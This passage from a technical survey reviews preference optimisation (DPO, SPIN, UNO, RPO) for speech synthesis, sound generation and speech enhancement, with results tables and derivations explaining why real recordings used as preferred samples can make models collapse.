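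Some open projects use DPO before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded only if its answer passes a check. The Allen Institute for AI's *Tulu 3* report (November 2024) describes SFT, then DPO with length-normalised log-probabilities, then this kind of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o rated the answers used for DPO, some of which came from the Tülu 3 model itself.

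The institute kept the same order for OLMo 3, released in November 2025. For the reasoning version, each DPO pair contained an answer from a large Qwen3 model and one from a very small Qwen3 model, with the larger model's answer preferred on the assumption that it is usually better. This method doesn't need a reward model or a judge to rank each pair. Further SFT on the larger model's answers did not help OLMo 3, but DPO on the pairs did, and it produced a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

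## The first speech and audio systems, 2024

Preference training reached speech about a year after DPO appeared, and in September 2024 *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* found only a handful of speech studies. The early systems differed mainly in where their good and bad examples came from. SpeechAlign used real recordings as good examples and the model's own speech as bad ones, Tango 2 compared only clips generated by the model, and UNO labelled clips individually.

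### Why likelihood training was not enough

The weaknesses of SFT for text also affect speech. A model trained only on real recordings can lose track of its position in the text when it continues its own output, and may then skip a word, repeat a phrase or stop early. The SFT loss penalises probability given to a token that skips a word no more than the same probability given to a token that sounds almost identical to the recorded one.

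Flat delivery is a different problem, because a monotone reading can have a high probability. Liu and colleagues, who applied DPO to DiTAR, point out that a model may produce monotone speech from an emotional voice sample, so users have to generate several clips and choose one. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Human Feedback*, note that researchers judge speech systems by listeners' ratings but don't use those ratings in training.

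Nobody can judge a sequence of speech tokens by eye, because it is a list of code numbers. Researchers can turn the tokens into sound for people to compare, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechAlign*, expected listeners to disagree and the work to be hard to scale, so they looked for pairs that needed no labelling.

### SpeechAlign's pairs

SpeechAlign generates speech in two stages. A language model based on SpeechGPT produces the first of eight layers of speech tokens from the text. A second network, SoundStorm, fills in the other seven, using a three-second sample of the target voice. SoundStorm was trained on first-layer tokens from real recordings, but at inference it receives the language model's tokens.

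Zhang and colleagues first checked whether this mismatch mattered. They plotted the language model's internal representations of real and generated tokens for 1,000 texts, and the two kinds formed separate clusters. They then used SoundStorm to produce speech from each kind. Speech from real tokens had a WER of 5.9% and a speaker similarity of 0.93, compared with 7.2% and 0.87 for generated tokens. The original recordings had a WER of 3.4%, so most of the added errors came from the codec and SoundStorm. Better first-layer tokens could lower the WER by only about 1.3 points.

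To build the pairs, the group took 50,000 recordings with transcripts from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. In each pair, the preferred sample was the recording's first-layer tokens, and the dispreferred sample was the tokens that the language model generated for the same transcript. To check these automatic labels, listeners compared 100 pairs after conversion to sound. They agreed with the label in 71% of pairs, preferred the model's version in 8%, and called the rest ties.

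After a round of training, the improved model generated new dispreferred samples for the next round. The dataset held 100,000 pairs from the second round on because the group kept the previous round's samples alongside the new ones.

### Comparing the training methods

Besides DPO, the group tried several other ways of learning from the same pairs. They trained a reward model and used it for PPO and to pick the best of several samples. They also tested Chain-of-Hindsight, which fine-tunes the model on both samples, with a prompt for high-quality speech before the real tokens and one for low-quality speech before the generated ones. When the model is used to generate speech, it always receives the high-quality prompt. Finally, they ran more SFT on the real tokens alone.

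The next table gives results on LibriSpeech test speakers, plus the WER on VCTK, whose speakers were not in the preference data. Six listeners rated each clip from 1 to 5 for quality and for similarity to the target voice.

| Method | WER | Speaker similarity | Quality rating | Voice rating | WER on VCTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 4.0% | | 4.40 | 4.06 | 2.4% |
| Starting model | 7.2% | 0.87 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 8.8% |
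| More SFT | 8.0% | 0.88 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 9.8% |
| Chain-of-Hindsight | 7.3% | 0.89 | 3.33 | 3.47 | 10.2% |
| Best of several samples | 8.0% | 0.88 | 3.40 | 3.70 | 7.5% |
| PPO | 7.1% | 0.89 | 3.60 | 3.87 | 8.5% |
| DPO, round 1 | 6.7% | 0.88 | 3.20 | 3.33 | 8.5% |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 3.67 | 3.40 | 8.0% |
| DPO, round 3 | 6.0% | 0.90 | 3.73 | 3.93 | 7.9% |

Three rounds of DPO reduced the WER by 1.2 points, close to the 1.3-point reduction that the earlier test suggested was possible. More SFT on the same recordings made the errors worse, so the gain came from contrasting the recordings with the model's own tokens, not from more training on good speech.

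DPO had three rounds and PPO had only one, so the table doesn't show that DPO is better. After one round each, DPO made fewer word errors, but listeners rated PPO's speech 0.4 points higher for quality and 0.54 points higher for voice. On VCTK, PPO scored slightly higher on both ratings even after DPO's third round.

Training on 250,000 preference pairs gave no larger gains than training on 50,000. One round of DPO also cut the WER of a much smaller language model, with 130 million parameters, from 11.4% to 9.3%. A fourth round on the main model made its speech worse. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model's samples had become too similar to the recordings for DPO to learn a useful difference.

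### Self-play fine-tuning for text

SpeechAlign follows SPIN, a method for text that appeared three months earlier. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe SPIN as a game between two versions of one model. The older version answers the prompts in an SFT dataset. The newer version learns to tell those answers from the dataset's own, then becomes the older version in the next round. With a logistic loss, SPIN uses the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the preferred one and the previous round's model as both the reference policy and the source of the dispreferred answer.

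The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, and used 50,000 of the same prompts. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Training after the first SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 |
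| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 |

As in SpeechAlign, more SFT on the good examples lowered performance, while contrasting them with the model's own output raised it. A second round with fresh answers improved performance more than training for longer within the first round. OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues, so the experiment shows a 7-billion-parameter model learning from the answers of stronger models, although the paper presents SPIN as a way to get more from human-written data.

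### What these pairs teach

In SPIN and SpeechAlign, no judge compares the two outputs, so the labels reflect only where each output came from. The reward that DPO learns from such labels can be worked out exactly. Let $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ be the distribution of the real examples, and suppose that every dispreferred sample comes from the reference policy. Among pairs that contain the outputs $a$ and $b$, the share in which $a$ is the preferred one is

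$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b) + p_{\mathrm{data}}(b)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} = \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} - \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $\log(p_{\mathrm{data}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

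$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen, Deng and colleagues proved the same formula for SPIN, writing λ for β. The examples and the calculations about repeated rounds below follow from the formula and are not findings of the SPIN or SpeechAlign papers.

Suppose a text has two possible readings. The first makes up 60% of the recordings and 40% of the model's output, and the second makes up the rest of each. At β = 1, the reference policy cancels out, and the optimal policy matches the data distribution, 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 0.1, the ratio of each reading's share of the recordings to its share of the model's output is raised to the tenth power. The first reading gets a weight of 0.4 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 23.07, and the second gets 0.6 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.0104. The optimal policy then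 produces the first reading about 99.95% of the time, although 40% of the recordings use the second. At β = 5, the first reading rises only from 40% to 44%.

A small β therefore makes the policy exaggerate whatever distinguishes recordings from its own output. This helps if the model skips words. But if a recording differs from the model's output only by an audible breath at the start, the policy learns to add a breath before almost every sentence, because the labels don't distinguish flaws in the model's speech from the speakers' harmless habits.

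The formula also implies that each round, if it reached its optimum, would multiply the policy's distance from the data, measured in log-odds, by $1 - 1/\beta$. At β = 5 the distance would shrink by a fifth in each round, but at β = 0.1 it would become nine times as large in the opposite direction, so a second round would give almost all the probability to the second reading. Chen, Deng and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for three rounds and still saw steady gains, which suggests that their training stopped well short of the optimum. They raised β to 5 for the last round, when the model was close to convergence.

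The loss printed in the SpeechAlign paper has no β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. In theory, the optimum is then the distribution of the recordings, as it is for SFT. Yet SFT made SpeechAlign's model worse and DPO made it better, so the difference must come from how the two methods learn from limited data. A likely reason is that DPO, unlike SFT, trains on the model's own mistakes.

The derivation assumes that the same output appears many times, sometimes as the preferred sample and sometimes as the dispreferred one. Real speech almost never repeats a token sequence exactly, so each recording in the dataset is always the preferred sample. Azar and colleagues described this problem of unanimous labels. It may partly explain why SpeechAlign's fourth round failed, since the labels still preferred the recording every time even though the model's samples had become similar to the recordings.

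### Tango 2 and its deliberately wrong sounds

*Tango 2* (Majumder, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the sound-effect generator Tango with the Diffusion-DPO loss on pairs of clips that Tango had generated. It ranked the clips with CLAP, a network that turns captions and sounds into comparable vectors and scores how well they match.

They made losing clips in several ways. The simplest was to generate four clips from one caption, keep the one with the highest CLAP score as the winner and treat the other three as losers. They also used GPT-4 to write captions that were close but wrong. For "People cheering and race cars racing by", one wrong caption described a crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past. The clip Tango generated from the wrong caption became the losing clip for the original caption. For captions that describe a sequence, GPT-4 changed the order of events or replaced one,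 for example by having a sewing machine start before a man speaks instead of after.

Two versions of CLAP then filtered the pairs, keeping those in which the winner matched the caption well and the gap between the scores was moderate. The limits on the gap removed near-ties and losers that were too obviously bad. This left 15,025 pairs, about 62% of them from altered captions. Training took 3.5 hours on two GPUs, with one epoch of SFT on the winners and four of DPO.

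For 50 test captions, at least four people rated each clip from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.81 to 3.99 for sound quality and from 3.77 to 4.07 for match to the caption. The CLAP score rose from 0.54 to 0.57, but CLAP scores had also been used to choose the training pairs.

The altered captions seem to have mattered most. Without them, the CLAP score stayed at 0.54 after training. The winner comes from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and the loser from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x')$, where $x'$ is the wrong caption. If the filter is ignored, the derivation for SPIN then gives a reward equal to the log of the ratio between these two probabilities, which is highest for sounds that fit the right caption and not the wrong one. Even so, Tango 2 was barely better than Tango at putting events in order, with an error rate of 0.870 compared with 0.882.

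Both clips in a pair are synthetic, so nothing in the DPO stage pushes the model towards real sound. The Fréchet audio distance, one measure of how far generated audio is from real audio, worsened slightly from 2.51 to 2.69. But it fell to 2.28 when the pairs with reworded captions were left out and those with reordered events were kept.

### UNO and labels without pairs

Chen, Hu and colleagues objected to SpeechAlign's pairs because a model's speech is not always worse than the recording, and because a matching recording may not exist. *Align-SLM* (2024) trained a model on a related task, continuing spoken passages. Listeners found its continuations more meaningful than the originals, which came from audiobooks and may have relied on earlier context. Later speech experiments also found that using recordings as preferred samples sometimes did harm.

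Pairing two of the model's own clips was difficult too, as the speech models of the time produced very similar clips for the same text and voice sample. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore varied the voice sample and labelled every clip separately as desirable or undesirable. Their method, uncertainty-aware optimisation (UNO), also records how much the judges disagreed, as a number $u$. Writing $R$ for the log-ratio of the policy's and the reference policy's probability of a clip, the loss is

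$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UNO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(R/u - Z) & \text{if the clip is desirable} \\ 1 - \sigma(Z - R/u) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The baseline $Z$ estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and takes the place of the second clip in a pair, an idea that comes from KTO, an earlier method for text. The factor $1/u$, which the group normalised, replaces β. Before normalisation, the initial update from a clip with $u$ = 0.1 is five times as strong as from one with $u$ = 0.5. The update also fades after a smaller change in probability, so a confident label (low $u$) makes learning faster without necessarily making the final change larger.

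Despite the paper's title, most of the labels came from simulated annotators, two networks called EDL and I-CNF that were trained on listeners' ratings of more than 20,000 synthetic clips. Each network labelled 200 clips desirable and 200 undesirable, and training on these clips took about ten minutes on one GPU. The group compared UNO with their own versions of SpeechAlign and PPO, starting from VoiceCraft, a speech model with 330 million parameters. The last column shows the quality score predicted by MOSNet, a network that was not used to label UNO's clips.

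| Method | WER | Speaker similarity | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | 8.4% | 0.84 | 3.65 |
| SpeechAlign with DPO | 7.2% | 0.91 | 3.86 |
| PPO | 7.7% | 0.88 | 3.85 |
| UNO, labels from EDL | 2.4% | 0.92 | 4.28 |
| UNO, labels from I-CNF | 2.6% | 0.91 | 4.31 |
| Human recordings | 2.0% | | 4.52 |

Ten listeners confirmed the improvement, giving VoiceCraft an average of 3.38 for naturalness, the I-CNF version of UNO 4.06 and human recordings 4.55. In a smaller test with real labels, three people sorted 400 clips, and the model trained on their labels scored 3.98. The same three people did the scoring, so the result shows that the model learned their preferences but is weaker evidence that other listeners would agree.

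UNO's large lead in word errors probably comes from its undesirable clips, which include cases where VoiceCraft repeated itself or broke off. SpeechAlign's dispreferred samples include such failures too, but mixed with many clips that read the text correctly. Tests with unbalanced labels also suggest that undesirable clips mattered more than desirable ones. Predicted quality fell from 4.31 to 4.20 with 200 undesirable clips and only 50 desirable ones, and to 4.01 with the numbers reversed.

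The uncertainty weights contributed much less. With the same weight for every clip, predicted quality still reached 4.24. The gain also depended on how often the starting model failed. On the 830-million-parameter VoiceCraft, which already made few errors, UNO reduced the WER only from 2.7% to 2.2% and raised predicted quality from 4.30 to 4.41.

The group also used UNO to change the speaker's emotion. They labelled good-quality clips as desirable if cheerful and undesirable if sad, using predicted valence, a measure of how pleasant the emotion sounds. Average valence rose from 0.55 to 0.67, slightly above the desirable clips' average of 0.65. Training the model only to imitate those clips would have aimed for their average, but also training it against the sad clips could push it higher.

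## Recordings against ranked model outputs, 2024 to 2025

In SpeechAlign, Zhang and colleagues reduced word errors by using real recordings as preferred samples. All their methods learned from the same pairs, so the study didn't test whether pairs made only from the model's own speech would work better. Between September 2024 and August 2025, four other groups compared the two kinds of pair, two in text-to-speech and two in cleaning damaged recordings. All four found that DPO worked better when the preferred sample was one of the model's own better outputs. Recordings brought little improvement, and in two of the systems they could ruin the model.

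### Four comparisons

In *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a 1.15-billion-parameter language model that generates speech tokens to produce ten clips for each text from LibriSpeech. One set of pairs put the recording against a randomly chosen clip. For the other set, they ranked the ten clips by speaker similarity and took preferred samples from the top 20% and dispreferred samples from the bottom 20%. The ranked pairs gave better results than the pairs with recordings on word errors, speaker similarity and predicted quality at β values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

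The comparison changed both the preferred and the dispreferred samples, because it paired the recordings with an average clip and the top-ranked clips with a bad one. Part of the advantage could come from the worse dispreferred samples. *Koel-TTS* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison. The model generated six clips per input, and the worst of the six was the dispreferred sample in both conditions. The preferred sample was either the best of the six or a recording from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook readings. The texts still differed somewhat, since the ranked set included difficult sentences written by a language model, for which no recordings existed.

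At the group's usual settings, with β at 0.01, training on the recordings raised the CER above 90%, so the speech was almost entirely unintelligible. Raising β to 1, halving the learning rate and stopping early prevented the collapse, but the model hardly improved.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, ran a similar test on speech enhancement, in which a model turns a noisy recording into a clean one. They sampled 32 candidates for each input, scored them with UTMOS and paired the best with the worst. For comparison, they replaced the best candidate with the clean recording. In both versions, they added an SFT term on the clean recording to the DPO loss.

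The next table shows the results of these two groups. The Koel-TTS figures for recordings come from the run with adjusted settings.

| System and measure | Before DPO | Recording preferred | Best model output preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koel-TTS, CER | 1.92% | 1.58% | 0.67% |
| Koel-TTS, speaker similarity | 0.712 | 0.710 | 0.737 |
| Enhancement with echo, NISQA | 2.51 | 2.50 | 2.87 |
| Enhancement with echo, speaker similarity | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.469 |
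| Enhancement without echo, NISQA | 3.92 | 3.91 | 4.05 |
| Enhancement without echo, speaker similarity | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.666 |

Hussain and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times. The 95% interval for the character error rate after training on recordings overlaps the starting model's, while the interval after training on ranked outputs lies well below both. In speech enhancement without echo, training on ranked outputs improved quality but somewhat reduced speaker similarity.

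The fourth comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from SpeechAlign's. They studied speech restoration, which deals with noise, echo, clipped peaks and missing high frequencies, and trained AnyEnhance, a masked generative model, for up to 20,000 steps. Its scores improved steadily with ranked pairs of model outputs but collapsed when clean recordings were the preferred samples.

Automatic scores could unfairly favour ranked outputs if real speech scores no higher than synthetic speech. In some of the tests by Tian and colleagues, the trained model scored higher than human recordings on speaker similarity and predicted quality, so imitating recordings more closely might not have raised those scores. This does not explain the Koel-TTS result, because human recordings in that test had a CER of 0.51% and a speaker similarity of 0.763, both better than any model in the table.

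SFT on good examples also helped little. Tian and colleagues saw only a marginal gain from an epoch of SFT on the top-ranked clips. Li and colleagues found almost no gain from further SFT on clean recordings, and AnyEnhance soon stopped improving whether SFT used recordings or the best model outputs. As in SpeechAlign, the models needed a contrast with worse speech, but in these studies contrasting recordings with model output was not enough.

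### What the ranked pairs achieved

Tian and colleagues got their best results at β = 0.01, the smallest value they tried. DPO made the generated clips longer than the recordings. Dividing the log-probabilities by length reduced this lengthening and made the results less sensitive to β, but none of the length-normalised runs matched ordinary DPO at β = 0.01. When the group ranked clips by word errors or predicted quality instead of speaker similarity, the chosen measure improved most and the other two also improved. Ranking clips by the sum of their ranks on all three measures gave the most balanced gains.

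Hussain and colleagues ranked clips by CER and speaker similarity together. A clip is in the top group if no other clip is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Within a group, clips with lower CER rank higher. They built 58,000 inputs, including 8,000 that used texts with features such as repeated words and alliteration.

They also tested reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which takes account of how much better the preferred clip is. Let $a$ be the gap in implicit reward and $b$ the measured gap in quality, multiplied by a constant η. The loss is

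$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

It reaches zero when $a = b$, so each pair has a finite target, as in IPO. The group converted the differences in CER and speaker similarity into values between 0 and 1 and added them. With η at 1, the target is therefore always below 2, and it is 1 for a pair with average differences on both measures. RPO was less sensitive than DPO to its settings and to training length. The published comparison with recordings uses DPO, so it is unclear whether a finite target would have prevented the collapse.

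The next table gives results for speakers who were not in the training data. Guidance changes how the model generates tokens, and it needs no preference pairs. At each step, the model predicts the next token with and without the text and voice sample, and the system exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

| Koel-TTS version | CER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.68% | 0.637 |
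| DPO | 0.89% | 0.667 |
| RPO | 1.17% | 0.681 |
| Guidance only | 0.57% | 0.720 |
| DPO and guidance | 0.55% | 0.729 |
| RPO and guidance | 0.55% | 0.729 |
| Human recordings | 0.80% | 0.771 |

DPO cut character errors by two-thirds, but guidance alone did better on both measures, and adding DPO to guidance brought only a small further gain. A developer who already uses guidance can therefore expect a smaller gain from preference training than the DPO row shows. The listening tests compared the finished Koel-TTS models with other systems, so they do not show how much of the models' quality came from DPO.

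For speech restoration, Zhang and colleagues built GenSR-Pref, a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, from the outputs of three types of model. AnyEnhance supplied most of the pairs, and an autoregressive model and a flow-matching model supplied a little over 3,000 each. A clip became the preferred sample only if it beat the other clip on all four measures: NISQA, DNSMOS, speaker similarity and SpeechBERTScore, which compares the content of the restored speech with that of the clean reference.

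DPO on these pairs raised predicted quality for all three model types. The table shows results on damaged audiobook recordings, where listeners also compared each model's output before and after training.

| Model | DNSMOS overall | NISQA | Speaker similarity | Listeners preferred trained / tie / preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 3.31 → 3.48 | 4.35 → 4.87 | 0.955 → 0.954 | 45.5% / 45.5% / 9.1% |
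| Autoregressive | 3.42 → 3.48 | 4.54 → 4.92 | 0.922 → 0.924 | 54.5% / 21.2% / 24.2% |
| Flow-matching | 3.28 → 3.37 | 4.18 → 4.83 | 0.931 → 0.930 | 36.4% / 42.4% / 21.2% |

The gains on automatic measures are partly circular, because the same measures selected the pairs. The listeners' judgements are better evidence, and they favoured the trained version of every model. But all the percentages are multiples of 1/33, so there may have been as few as 33 judgements per model. In that case, the trained flow-matching model won only 12 to 7, which could easily be due to chance.

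The masked model gained more from a larger dataset, but the gain grew less than the amount of data. Its NISQA score on the same test set rose by 0.31 with about 3,000 pairs and by 0.52 with 69,000.

Agreement among all four measures also worked better than ranking by one. The following results are for the autoregressive model on another restoration test.

| Measure used to rank | DNSMOS overall | NISQA | SpeechBERTScore | Speaker similarity |
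|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 3.294 | 4.556 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| All four | 3.331 | 4.850 | 0.803 | 0.904 |
| DNSMOS overall | 3.317 | 4.600 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| NISQA | 3.300 | 4.810 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| SpeechBERTScore | 3.291 | 4.612 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.285 | 4.577 | 0.792 | 0.901 |

Ranking by NISQA alone slightly lowered the content score, and ranking by speaker similarity slightly lowered DNSMOS. Ranking by four measures together gave the best result in every column except SpeechBERTScore, where it trailed by 0.001. It even gave a higher NISQA score than ranking by NISQA alone, perhaps because pairs on which four measures agree contain fewer mistaken labels.

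The group then used the DPO-trained AnyEnhance to clean singing recordings that had no clean originals, and fine-tuned an older restoration model, Voicefixer, on the results. Voicefixer's NISQA score on real singing rose from 2.92 to 3.31. This shows that a restoration model's output can serve as training data, but not how much DPO contributed, because the group did not run the same test with AnyEnhance before DPO.

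### Telling recordings apart by their origin

The most direct explanation for why recordings fail is that they are too easy to distinguish from the policy's own speech. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the implicit reward was higher for the recording than for the model's clip in 99.9% of pairs after only 20 updates. Hussain and colleagues saw the loss fall almost to zero within a few hundred updates, and the AnyEnhance run with recordings also reached nearly perfect accuracy.

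DPO can separate preferred clips from rejected ones using any difference that holds across the pairs. If recordings contain certain tokens slightly more often than the model's speech does, raising the probability of those tokens separates every pair. Each pair's weight in the gradient then drops towards zero, and the policy learns little about pronunciation or voice. When both clips come from the same model, the policy cannot separate them by origin, so it has to learn something related to the ranking.

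Speech sequences are long, which makes this shortcut easier. Koel-TTS uses 21.5 frames a second with eight tokens each, so a ten-second clip has 1,720 tokens. A pair's weight falls to 0.05 when the gap in implicit reward reaches 3. At β = 1, the two log-ratios need to differ by only 3, or about 0.0017 per token, which is a shift of about 0.2% in the average token's relative probability. At β = 0.01, they must differ by 300, or a shift of about 19% per token.

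This calculation is not in the Koel-TTS paper, but it is consistent with both of the paper's results with recordings. At β = 1, training nearly stops before the speech can change much, while at β = 0.01 it pushes the model a hundred times further in a direction that has little to do with speech quality. Ranked pairs did well at β = 0.01, probably because the difference between two of the model's own clips varies from pair to pair, so no single shift works for all of them.

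Li and colleagues explain their result differently, suggesting that a preferred recording pushes the model in the same direction as the SFT term, which leaves DPO little to add. Their scores fit this account, since DPO with recordings scored 2.50 on NISQA for speech with echo and SFT alone scored 2.51. But DPO also pushes down the dispreferred sample, which SFT does not. Easy separation would account for the same scores, because only the SFT term is left once the DPO gradient fades. The SFT term cannot explain the two text-to-speech results either, because the loss did not include one.

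SpeechAlign's pairs had the same structure and still reduced word errors, so easy separation cannot be the whole explanation. SpeechAlign's starting model made more than twice as many word errors as Koel-TTS did, so it may have had more to gain from recordings. A recording can also lose its advantage when a codec turns it into tokens. Vu and colleagues found that real recordings had fewer word errors than speech from the model CosyVoice, but that most of this advantage disappeared once the recordings had passed through CosyVoice's token representation.

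### Pairs from another type of model

Recordings are also off-policy, and Hussain and colleagues concluded that both samples in each pair should come from the model's own output distribution. Their experiment cannot show whether off-policy data caused the failure, because the recordings were also easy to recognise.

The restoration experiments help separate the two properties. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their three models on pairs from each type of model, using about 3,000 pairs each time. Pairs from another type of model are off-policy, but both clips in a pair have the same origin, so the policy cannot use origin to pick the winner. The table gives NISQA scores on the damaged audiobook recordings.

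| Model trained | No DPO | Autoregressive pairs | Masked pairs | Flow-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 4.54 | 4.87 | 4.60 | 4.78 |
| Masked | 4.35 | 4.32 | 4.65 | 4.47 |
| Flow-matching | 4.18 | 4.47 | 4.27 | 4.65 |

Every model improved most with its own type of pair. Other types usually helped too, but less. They harmed the masked model most. Flow-matching pairs raised its NISQA score but reduced its DNSMOS score from 3.31 to 3.23, and both other types lowered its content score.

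Still, none of these runs collapsed, although the same masked model did collapse with recordings. Off-policy data can therefore explain a smaller gain and even some damage, but not the collapse on its own. Easy separation is a good candidate for the additional cause, since it is the main factor that recordings add.

The group proposed that each type of model has its own direction of improvement. To test this, they used a speech network to turn clips into vectors, subtracted the dispreferred clip's vector from the preferred clip's, and measured the cosine similarity between these differences. The average was 0.0075 among autoregressive pairs, 0.0102 among flow-matching pairs and 0.0045 among masked pairs. Between pairs from different types of model, it ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0072.

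The similarity scores match the training results, as autoregressive and flow-matching pairs resembled each other most and those two models also learned well from each other's data. But all the scores are close to zero, so the differences hardly share a direction even within one type. The autoregressive pairs were also almost as similar to the flow-matching pairs as to one another. The scores are therefore much weaker evidence for the proposal than the training results.

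### Whether the margin grows by suppression

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse of AnyEnhance to a shortcut in the DPO loss. A policy can widen the margin by making its own outputs much less probable, without learning to produce anything like the recording. In the run with recordings, the margin grew far larger than in ordinary DPO, and the plot's axis runs to 100,000.

The recording's probability cannot exceed 1, so a margin that keeps growing must eventually depend on lowering the rejected output's probability. The margin combines the changes in both probabilities, so its growth does not show how much each contributed. If the model had moved all the probability it took from rejected outputs to the recordings, it should have produced speech like them. The collapse suggests that much of that probability went to other outputs, as in the harmful cases of likelihood displacement.

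Suppression is also possible with ranked pairs, so it does not by itself explain why recordings did worse. Two clips from the same model have much in common, so their probabilities tend to fall together and the margin between them grows more slowly. A recording has less in common with the model's speech, so the policy can suppress what is typical of its own output without lowering the recording's probability as much. On this view, recordings did worse because they are easy to tell apart from model output, which leads training to suppress that output consistently. None of the four studies tested this combined explanation directly.

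Suppressing a model's original outputs is also a poor predictor of harm. Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice on recordings using four preference losses. All four made the model's original outputs less probable, but two reduced word errors and two increased them.

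## When recordings or a stronger model's speech help, 2025 to 2026

A model trained on its own ranked clips can learn only from speech it can already produce. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues more generally that DPO cannot directly raise the probability of excellent outputs that are missing from the pairs. Recordings and speech from a stronger model can supply such examples. Whether they help depends on the loss, how else the two samples in a pair differ, and how much better the examples still are after tokenisation.

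### Laughter, sighs and coughs

Recordings should be most useful for sounds that a model often gets wrong. In *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the speech enhancement team in the previous section) studied 18 kinds of non-verbal sound, such as laughter, sighs and coughs. Tags in the text mark where the model should make each sound. They fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter model CosyVoice2 on tagged Mandarin recordings, then used it to generate eight clips for each text in a 100-hour subset of the data.

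A speech recogniser scored the clips by transcribing both words and non-verbal sounds. The combined error rate works like CER but counts each non-verbal tag as one more symbol. If the model leaves out the laugh in a sentence with nine syllables and one laugh, the combined error rate is 10%.

Before preference training, the model had a combined error rate of 3.47%, and 32.78% on the non-verbal sounds alone. The table gives the same two rates after one epoch on four kinds of pair. Rates can exceed 100% because added sounds count as errors.

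| Preferred sample | Dispreferred sample | DPO: combined | DPO: non-verbal | DPO + SFT: combined | DPO + SFT: non-verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Worst clip | 93.42% | 104.89% | 9.43% | 39.33% |
| Recording if it scored better than the best clip, otherwise best clip | Worst clip | 65.18% | 75.22% | 7.64% | 33.22% |
| Best clip | Clip without non-verbal sounds | 22.95% | 52.89% | 3.68% | 25.56% |
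| Best clip | Worst clip | 2.59% | 21.33% | 3.03% | 23.00% |

With recordings as the preferred samples, DPO alone destroyed the model's speech. Adding an SFT term prevented the collapse, but the model still made more than twice as many errors as before training. Poor recordings don't explain the collapse, because DPO still raised the error rate to 65.18% in the second row, where a recording was used only if it had fewer errors than the model's best clip.

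The third row shows that pairs can do damage even when they include no recordings. Li and colleagues point out that the model rarely omitted the non-verbal sounds, so training against clips without them taught it to avoid a mistake it seldom made. As with the pairs that include recordings, one feature separates every preferred sample from every dispreferred one, so the result fits the idea that DPO goes wrong when pairs are too easy to tell apart. The squeezing effect may also contribute, since a clip without laughter is an unlikely output for a text that asks for laughter.

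Even with the best pairs, which matched the best clips with the worst, a second epoch of DPO raised the combined error rate from 2.59% to 31.32%. With the SFT term, the rate rose only from 3.03% to 3.29% over three epochs. The pairs with recordings may therefore have caused the same kind of collapse, but sooner.

Eleven native speakers compared a DPO-trained model with one that had received more SFT instead. This model's DPO pairs were ranked by UTMOS as well as by errors. The comparison used 391 texts, each with at least two non-verbal sounds, and five listeners judged each pair of clips.

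| Question | DPO better | Tie | SFT better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the non-verbal sounds correct? | 17.4% | 68.6% | 14.0% |
| Are the words correct? | 9.5% | 83.4% | 7.1% |
| Which clip sounds more natural overall? | 34.5% | 30.6% | 34.9% |

Listeners noticed a small gain in accuracy but none in naturalness. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the naturalness of the same two models on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the DPO-trained model 2.97 and the other 2.37. An automatic judge's scores can therefore improve when people hear no improvement.

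### Losses that can learn from recordings

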